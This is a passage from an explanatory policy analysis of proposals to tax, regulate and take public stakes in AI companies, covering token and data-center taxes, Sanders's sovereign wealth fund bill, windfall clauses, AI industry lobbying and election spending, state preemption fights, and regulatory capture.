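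The tax would raise little at its starting rates. If it applied to all of OpenAI's $50 billion in annualized revenue, it would bring in about $1.5 billion a year. The grants would have to fund full-time jobs with health insurance and paid leave. If each job cost $80,000 a year, $1.5 billion would pay for fewer than 19,000 jobs, compared with about 30,000 recent layoffs at Amazon alone.

Under the bill's special rule for open-weight models, the business running the model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This would stop businesses from avoiding the tax by downloading a free model, but officials would have to work out why a business employed fewer people. A new company that never hired anyone would be especially difficult to assess.

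Korinek and Lockwood advise exempting businesses, but the bill does not, because Casar wants to reduce the tax advantage of replacing workers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a similar 3% tax in 2025. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay 10%, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

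Critics worry that businesses would pass the tax on to their customers. The effect would be tiny at first. If AI accounts for 2% of a company's costs, a 3% tax that the developer passes on in full adds 0.06% to those costs. If AI one day accounted for half of the company's costs, the tax would add 1.5%.

### Wyden's data-center tax and Warren's plans

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wants to tax data centers instead of tokens. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a tax on the gross receipts of U.S. data centers at a "low single-digit rate." The tax would exempt small local operators and ordinary corporate computer departments. Most operators would pay less on facilities with equipment from before 2024.

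A company that runs AI on its own servers may have no data-center sales to tax. The plan would therefore set a minimum for the largest companies' taxable receipts, equal to their costs plus a profit margin. For example, if a data center cost $1 billion a year to run and the margin was 10%, the company would pay tax on at least $1.1 billion. The proposed rule would cover operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets and customers that spend at least $2 billion a year on data-center services.

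At a 3% rate, an operator with $10 billion in receipts and $1 billion in profit would owe $300 million, or 30% of its profit. According to the proposal, the largest technology companies would bear most of the tax. That is plausible while data centers are scarce, because operators already charge as much as customers will pay. But over several years, operators would probably build less and charge customers more.

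Senator Ron Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October that would end several tax breaks for data centers, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). A separate bill would improve unemployment insurance and support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced a narrower bill in July to end immediate deduction for AI data centers.

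Wyden's staff argue that companies are building so fast that they don't need the tax breaks. This is true of projects like the one that returns $200. But ending immediate deduction would also tax the normal return and could stop projects like the one that returns $105. A better policy would keep immediate deduction but remove the subsidy companies get when they also deduct interest on the same investment.

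A tax on American data centers might also move them abroad. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Tax Foundation warned that neither Wyden's nor Warner's plan covered foreign data centers. Wyden's staff proposed taxing data centers in space but left open how to treat foreign ones that serve American customers. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, fears that blocking data centers would send jobs abroad, but he wants to end subsidies for them and expects companies to build them without that support.

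Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on the energy that data centers use, according to Fulton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. She combined it with a wealth tax and a minimum corporate tax, which would reach much more of the gains from AI than an energy tax could. An energy tax would charge an unprofitable data center as much as a very profitable one that used the same amount of electricity, so it makes more sense as a way to reduce pressure on the power grid.

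Leddy describes a House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon that would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. An AI data center that used 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million, which is small compared with the billions of dollars it can cost to build and equip one of that size.

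Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced another bill in September. It would fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits with new taxes on AI and digital advertising (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on the largest AI developers, paid in shares.

None of these proposals has become law. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the newly elected one takes over, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Until January 2029, any bill would probably need President Trump's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

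Opponents of AI taxes are also trying to block them at the state level. In July 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, adopted a model law against state taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025).

### The main options compared

The third column gives the people or companies that would probably bear each tax in the end, whoever sent the money to the government.

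| Tax | What it applies to | Who probably pays | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax | Profit above the normal return | Shareholders | The government must refund losses |
| Windfall-profits tax | Profit above a set level | Shareholders | Punishes successful risks without sharing losses |
| Consumption tax | Household spending | Consumers, including people living on wealth | Misses wealth that owners never spend |
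| Token tax on consumers | Personal use of AI | Mostly users | Leaves out business use |
| Token tax on everyone | All AI sales or use | AI companies, businesses and their customers | Discourages useful AI in production |
| Compute or data-center tax | Chips, computing power or data-center revenue | Operators at first, customers later | Discourages investment or moves it abroad |
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers | Their owners and customers | Nobody has a good definition of a robot |
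| Higher capital gains tax | Increases in the value of shares and other assets | Investors and founders | Also taxes ordinary saving |
| Tax on autonomous AI capital | Resources that AI systems control | AI systems or their owners | Governments may be unable to collect it |

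## Should the public own a share of AI companies?

A tax on profit raises nothing from an AI company that makes losses, however valuable the company becomes. A government that owned shares in the company would gain as their price rose. If the shares carried votes, the public could also influence what the company does. Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), and OpenAI has proposed one itself.

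### A stake and a profit tax compared

Suppose investors put $30 billion into a new AI company. It loses $5 billion a year for six years, and then either fails or finds a buyer. The table compares what the government receives by then from a 10% stake, which it got for free at the start, and from a 10% tax on the company's profit.

| What happens after six years | 10% stake | 10% profit tax |
|---|---|---|
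| The company fails | $0 | $0 |
| A buyer pays $30 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| A buyer pays $200 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| A buyer pays $2 trillion | $200 billion | $0 |

The tax may still raise money later, because a buyer pays $200 billion only if it expects large profits. But the buyer may be able to deduct some of the company's past losses first, or report the profits in a country with lower taxes. The stake pays $20 billion at the sale whatever happens afterwards. It also pays the most when AI succeeds most, which may be when many people have lost their wages.

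Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a future in which AI can do every job. They conclude that giving everyone some capital, or taxing capital to fund a basic income, is most likely to reduce inequality permanently, so public ownership isn't the only option. They also expect computers and robots to become scarcer than the software that runs on them, so that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of the hardware. If so, a public stake in OpenAI could miss most of the gains.

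### A one-time tax paid in shares

The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose that companies making generative AI pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. They want a rate high enough to give the public a voice and to compensate workers and creators, but low enough to keep most private investment. They admit these aims conflict, and leave the rate for the political process to decide.

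They rule out a controlling government stake, so they want to levy the tax only once. If a company gave the government 5% of its equity every year, the government would own most of it after 14 years.

The public's voting rights would depend on the type of share it received. If companies issued their existing kinds of shares, the public would get ordinary votes at one company and a mix of shares with more and fewer votes at another. Companies could instead move their AI business into a separate entity and give the public shares in that. This would leave their other businesses alone but make the value of the public's stake easier to manipulate. Congress could also design a new kind of share with fixed board seats, votes and rights to profit.

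Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue for public ownership on the grounds that AI companies trained their models on other people's work without permission, that their products may replace workers and reproduce discrimination, and that their success concentrates wealth. A settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, offers a small precedent. It gave a 23% stake in the company to the people whose rights Clearview had allegedly violated.

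The government could give the shares directly to citizens or put them in a public fund. Direct ownership would be more visible, but millions of small shareholders rarely influence a company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that a fund keep its shares so it can vote, and borrow against them if it needs cash.

### Sanders's plan for half of the industry

U.S. Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would make each large AI company issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, leaving its existing owners with half. The new shares would match the old ones class by class, so the Treasury would also get half of any shares with extra votes.

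The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, the hardware in them, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore reach chipmakers and cloud companies as well as model developers, which makes sense if Growiec and colleagues are right about where the income will go. But the threshold is abrupt, because a company with $201 million in receipts would give up half its shares while one with $199 million would give up none.

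Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have 90 days to separate the two. Google would have to separate its AI models from a search engine that relies on them. The search case against Google took almost five years to produce much milder remedies.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would also elect as many directors to each company's board as the fund's votes allowed. Shareholders could not sue those directors for putting the five goals ahead of profit.

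Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but noted that the general idea had supporters in the AI industry.

### How much would each person get?

In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year. The table applies that percentage to three possible stakes, assuming a population of 340 million.

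| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $103 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,029 |

The first row is close to a real offer. OpenAI was in early talks to give the US government a 5% stake, as part of a plan for other leading AI companies to do the same, according to a Financial Times report cited in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The value in that row is based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in a March 2026 funding round. Half of OpenAI would supply only about 6% of Sanders's $7 trillion, so most of the money would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers.

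Cash is a harder problem for Sanders's fund. Many technology companies pay small dividends or none. If the companies paid out 0.5% of their value each year, the fund would receive $35 billion, a tenth of what it needs. Under the bill, no payment can force the fund to sell shares, so the commission would have to sell some by choice, which would shrink the public's stake, or find another source of cash.

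The $7 trillion figure also depends on the companies keeping their value after the law passes. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government couldn't lose money it had never invested, but people who relied on the payments would receive less.

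### What AI companies have proposed

OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy, and OpenAI warned that a few firms like itself might otherwise collect most of the gains.

Sanders's bill also lists Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund, which overstates its position. Anthropic included such funds in a list of ideas for scenarios with dramatic job losses, and noted that the list didn't necessarily represent its policy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions wealth funds and shared equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, but says the company is less certain about the right answers in that area.

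OpenAI and Anthropic may have selfish reasons to want the government as a shareholder. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that they may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Giving up a 5% stake would be worth it to the companies if the government then protected the value of the other 95%.

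### Lessons from Alaska and Norway

Alaska's Permanent Fund has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. It now holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. It fell by about 70% between 2022 and 2025 because politicians decided to spend more of the fund's earnings on the state budget, not because the fund had shrunk by a similar amount.

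In 2016, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the state's dividend during a budget crisis. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to a payment, because the legislature has to approve it. Payments from Sanders's fund would also depend on votes in Congress, so people would have no automatic right to the $1,000 either.

Norway's fund is worth about $2 trillion and makes no payments to individuals. It supports the national budget, and the government aims to spend only the expected return, which it puts at 3% a year. The fund invests outside Norway, in thousands of companies, and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. It therefore doesn't depend on the success of one industry or run the companies it invests in. Sanders's fund would do both. OpenAI's proposal is closer to Norway's model because its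 investments would be broader.

Even small stakes can influence politics. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules its sovereign wealth fund uses to exclude companies, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which had become too important to its returns. A government that owned half of these companies would find it even harder to act against them.

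Critics say that neither fund is a precedent for taking shares from private owners. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that Norway and Alaska saved money from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is also a public resource, because developers built it from humanity's collective knowledge. That is a fair argument for giving the public something, but it doesn't show that the right share is half, or explain why Americans should receive all of it when much of that knowledge came from other countries.

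### Can companies bind themselves?

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) argue that companies might sign one because it earns goodwill now and costs almost nothing until they are enormously rich. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profit as a share of world output. The table shows their sample rates, with dollar amounts for a world economy of $120 trillion.

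| Part of yearly profit | Share of world output | Given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

Under the clause, Alphabet would have had to give away about $240 million on its $144 billion of US profit in 2025. A company that earned $3 trillion would give away about $371 billion, or 12%. The clause does not address ordinary fortunes, and like a profit tax, it would collect nothing when investors sold a loss-making company for $200 billion.

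A signed contract would be legally binding, but someone has to be able to sue if the company breaks it. The charities that expect the money could have that right if the contract named them. The company might still move profits to a business that never signed. A company that earned more than 1% of the world's output could also afford the best lawyers and would have a great deal of political influence.

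OpenAI's history shows how such promises can change. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. It will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

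The foundation's stake is already far larger than the 5% that OpenAI discussed giving to the government. But the foundation, not voters, decides which causes receive the money. It also has strong formal powers because it appoints the company's directors, although nearly all the foundation's own directors initially sat on the company's board as well. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the foundation's charitable duties and the commitments OpenAI made to them in the restructuring, but ordinary citizens generally can't.

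OpenAI's main business is now a public-benefit corporation, like Anthropic. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They can choose a safer, less profitable product, but they don't have to share any profit with the public. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over the balance, not people harmed by the product. Shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed on a stock exchange. Companies can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had done so the year before.

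### Would people still invest?

Once a government has taken shares from existing AI companies, future investors will expect to lose some of their shares too. In the earlier example, a project cost $100 and had an even chance of returning $210 or nothing, so its average return of $105 was just enough to justify investing. If the government takes a free 10% stake, investors receive $94.50 on average for their $100. With a 50% stake they receive $52.50, so in both cases they do better to keep their money.

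The cash-flow tax described earlier avoids this problem because the government pays its share of the cost. A government could also buy shares at the market price, but it would earn only what other investors earn. A government that receives shares for free captures more of the economic rent, but it also takes part of the normal return.

Even after the tax that Sanders calls one-time, the bill would require a company to give the Treasury a matching share whenever it issued one to anyone else, including its own staff. Suppose the Treasury owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of that, and the Treasury must still own half, or $55 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, so the fundraising costs them $5 billion. This is a serious problem in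 an industry that depends on outside investors.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment and might slow AI development. They think AI is lucrative enough to withstand this, and that the harm AI already does is the greater concern. Their argument is more convincing for a small stake than for half of a company. People who want AI to develop more slowly may not consider a slowdown a drawback.

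Analysts who spoke to The Center Square predicted that Sanders's bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American after a foreign merger if its former shareholders owned more than half of the merged company, or if it was still run mainly from the United States and did significant business there. A company with substantial operations in its new country could escape these rules. The rules would also have little effect on a founder who started a new AI company abroad, for example in Toronto.

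### Is it a tax or a taking?

A tax paid in shares avoids one of the main problems with taxing wealth, which is that officials have to value private companies and the owners have to find the cash. Officials can collect 10% of a company's shares without knowing what they are worth. They still need a valuation if a fund bases its payments on the value of its shares. Sanders's bill would use the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, so an inflated price could lead Congress to spend too much.

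But a tax paid in shares rather than dollars is easier to challenge in court. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects a tax. If a court called the share transfer a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares, and the public would gain very little. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax paid in oyster shells, and that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them. They concede that nobody has tested whether courts would treat publicly traded shares like cash, and shares in private companies are harder to compare with cash.

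The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. If the levy counted as a direct tax, Mississippi would have to raise as much per resident as California, although California has far more AI companies. Sanders tries to avoid this rule by calling the levy an excise, a tax on an activity. Yet Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that their similar tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect, which opponents could use to argue that the levy is a direct tax.

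### Can an owner regulate its own company?

DeHaven argues that the government can't stay neutral towards AI companies if it owns part of them, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. A safety rule that cut a company's value by $100 billion would cost a fund with half the shares $50 billion.

The government already has a similar conflict, because it taxes profits. At the full 21% rate, it gets 21 cents of each extra dollar of a company's profit. If the public also owned half the shares, its claim would rise to 60.5 cents. A 5% stake would raise it only to about 25 cents, so the objection is much weaker for small stakes.

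Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still use other money, and would be under pressure to do so if millions of people depended on the yearly payments.

Competition could suffer too. An investor who owns half of every AI company gains nothing when one of them takes customers from another by cutting its price. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the companies' managers would know that they all had the same largest owner.

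Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their benefits for democracy. A public owner could also have a better reason than other shareholders to care about harm, since the people it represents include the bystanders. In the worked example at the start, the harmful design earned $2 more than the safer one but did $4 more harm. With half the shares, the public would get only $1 of the extra profit but suffer all $4 of the extra harm. A public owner that counted both would vote for the safer design.

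A public owner without votes couldn't change the decision, and one that wanted only dividends would vote for the harmful design. The commission's instructions therefore matter as much as the size of its stake. Sanders's bill gives it five goals without ranking them, so if a safer product meant fewer jobs, the commissioners could justify putting either safety or jobs first.

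## Will governments regulate and tax AI companies well?

Taxes, safety rules and public ownership stakes improve what AI companies do only if governments design them well and keep them in force. Elected officials need votes, but they also hear from companies that know more about AI than they do and stand to gain or lose far more money than any single voter.

### Why regulation may serve the regulated

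In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulations that govern them, and that officials administer those regulations mainly for the industries' benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A government can do things for companies that they can't do themselves, such as keep out new competitors. Stigler noted that the agency regulating US airlines hadn't allowed any new major carrier to start since 1938.

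Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits to hold back a competitor, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

Large companies have an advantage in fights over regulation even when the public has more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $400 million a year each, or $2 billion in total, and would be worth $10 a year to each of 340 million Americans, or $3.4 billion. The rule would make the country $1.4 billion a year better off. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while an individual has little reason to spend a week studying AI policy for $10 a year, especially since they would get the same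 benefit if other people did the work.

Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the industry for information or hope to work there later. The theory has trouble explaining some cases, such as Congress's deregulation of the airlines in 1978, which most airlines opposed. It is also hard to refute, because Stigler's followers can call it capture both when a company fights rules that cost it money and when it asks for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.

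### What AI companies spend on politics

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

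These sums are small compared with what the companies could lose. Casar's proposed 3% tax would cost OpenAI about $1.5 billion a year, while the three companies are currently spending on lobbying at a rate of $30 million a year. Even if OpenAI paid that whole amount itself, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a year of the tax by two percentage points.

The industry has put much more into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The center, which campaigns for limits on such money, argues that it drowns out the public. Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South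 Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's gifts went to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that it didn't spend them on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

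### Did the election money work?

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

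In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most other Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. But Democrats did well overall and won the House, so the results don't prove that AI money hurt any candidate. Sam Altman had already said in October that the industry's political spending clearly wasn't working.

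This spending has purposes besides winning elections, since money for a candidate who is certain to win can still buy goodwill. Just before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry buying goodwill this way. Its main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of its influence came from lawmakers' fear of its record, which is now less frightening.

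The split between the AI networks counts against the prediction that a united industry will buy weak rules. But it is a poor substitute for an organized public, since both sides depend on people who own AI companies. Capture should also be hardest during elections, when voters are watching, and easier two years later, when few of them will follow the drafting of an audit standard.

### The fight over state AI laws

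Congress has passed little AI legislation, so the most important American rules on AI safety come from states. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the largest models to plan how to prevent catastrophes. In 2026 Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to add independent auditors, who would check whether developers follow their own safety policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

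Opponents of state AI laws say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

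An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument against each federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of the latest attempts is a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which suggests that existing federal rules already override laws like Colorado's.

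Lawsuits can help get an AI law replaced even if no court rules against it. Colorado's 2024 law was one of the broadest in the country. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits weren't the only cause, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

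In Congress, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo audits and publish transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would also stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

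In November Trahan proposed changing this so that federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. This is one of the most important parts of the bill, because a national minimum stops states from attracting companies with weaker rules but still lets them fix gaps that Congress leaves, which a national maximum would prevent. But someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective, and companies would still face different rules in different states.

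None of this has become law. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. By mid-September, eleven had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). So far the industry has mostly avoided federal laws, though its opponents have mostly managed to protect state laws.

### What voters say about taxing AI

Polls suggest that politicians could win votes by taxing AI. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64% of registered voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. A group called Project 270 published it, and the pollsters included Impact Research, a firm that works for Democrats. In a June survey published by Working Families Power, which is allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large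 corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers.

Both publishers probably welcomed the results, and the June question describes the companies in a way that encourages people to say yes. Support might fall if the question mentioned higher prices or fewer data centers. Still, other evidence supports the results. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Some Republicans are interested too. Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", according to Fulton.

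Majority support often isn't enough to pass a tax, because people who favor it may care more about other issues when they vote, while the tax is a top concern for the companies that would pay it. The data center votes suggest that people give an issue more weight when they expect the costs to fall on their own town.

### When governments undercut each other

A government that resists lobbying can still fear losing companies to its neighbors. Suppose AI companies earn $200 billion of profit and can report it in either of two states, A and B. They split it evenly if the states charge the same tax rate, but if the rates differ, they report 90% of it in the state with the lower rate. Each state can charge 10% or 6%.

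| | B charges 10% | B charges 6% |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 10% | A gets $10 billion, B gets $10 billion | A gets $2 billion, B gets $10.8 billion |
| A charges 6% | A gets $10.8 billion, B gets $2 billion | A gets $6 billion, B gets $6 billion |

A collects more by charging 6% whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore charge 6% and collect $6 billion each, although they could have collected $10 billion each. The same can happen with safety rules if companies move to whichever state requires the least.

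The trap depends on how easily companies move. In this example, a state that cuts its rate from 10% to 6% raises more revenue only if over two-thirds of the other state's business moves there. For a cut from 10% to 9%, just over a ninth is enough, which is why states tend to undercut each other a little at a time.

An agreement can end tax competition if it removes the reward for cheating. A mere promise to charge 10% fails because each government gains by breaking it. The global minimum tax described earlier works better because if one country taxes below the minimum, another can collect the difference. Congress could do the same for American states by setting a national minimum.

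A government can also escape this competition on its own by taxing or regulating sales to its residents. If half the customers live in each state and each state taxes only the profit from its own customers, A gets $10 billion at 10% and $6 billion at 6%, whatever rate B sets. The company can't lower its tax by moving its headquarters. The EU's AI Act works the same way, since developers anywhere must follow it if they want European customers.

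Control over sales works best for large markets. A company may decide a small country isn't worth the trouble, and the United States has threatened tariffs over taxes on its technology firms. Control over sales also doesn't stop criminals from using a model somewhere else. European rules give a hospital little protection if hackers attack it with a model released in a country without such rules. Risks like this need an agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

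Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Fulton that if America taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere", and named China as the destination. That is a serious objection to taxing data centers or research, but a much weaker one to taxing AI services sold to Americans, because a Chinese company selling them would also have to pay the tax.

### Do the gains spread without a fight?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes most people richer only if companies use it to make workers more valuable, for example by creating new tasks for them, instead of only replacing them. Workers also need enough bargaining power to get a share of the extra output. Neither happens automatically, because the people who control a technology tend to develop it in ways that benefit themselves.

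Acemoglu and Johnson therefore emphasize the countervailing power of unions, voters and other groups strong enough to oppose the owners. Their main example is the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. In those years, workers gained the right to organize, most men gained the vote, and industries such as the railways created many new kinds of jobs.

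Allen explains the same figures differently. In his account, the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, and wages caught up once owners had invested enough of their profits. This would have happened to some extent even without unions. The two explanations are compatible, and we can't determine from British history how much each cause contributed. But even on Allen's account, ordinary workers waited about two generations for their wages to catch up, so it gives governments little reason not to intervene.

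AI could also weaken the countervailing power that Acemoglu and Johnson want to strengthen. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If a company can replace its workers with software, the workers have to rely on their votes, so political influence would matter more at the same time as the AI industry gains more of it.

### Can regulation protect the largest companies?

Many economists worry that rules meant to restrain big companies will crush small ones, because a start-up can't spread the cost of lawyers and new software over millions of customers as a large company can. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that the EU began enforcing in May 2018.

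Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, venture capital investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of those that were never released might have become popular.

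Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, began, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. The market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators were watching most closely.

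These studies measure the privacy law's harms but not the benefits of more privacy, so they don't show that the law was a mistake. They do show that a rule can strengthen the companies it was partly aimed at. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying expensive duties only to the largest AI developers, as the FRONTIER Act and the strictest part of the EU's AI Act do.

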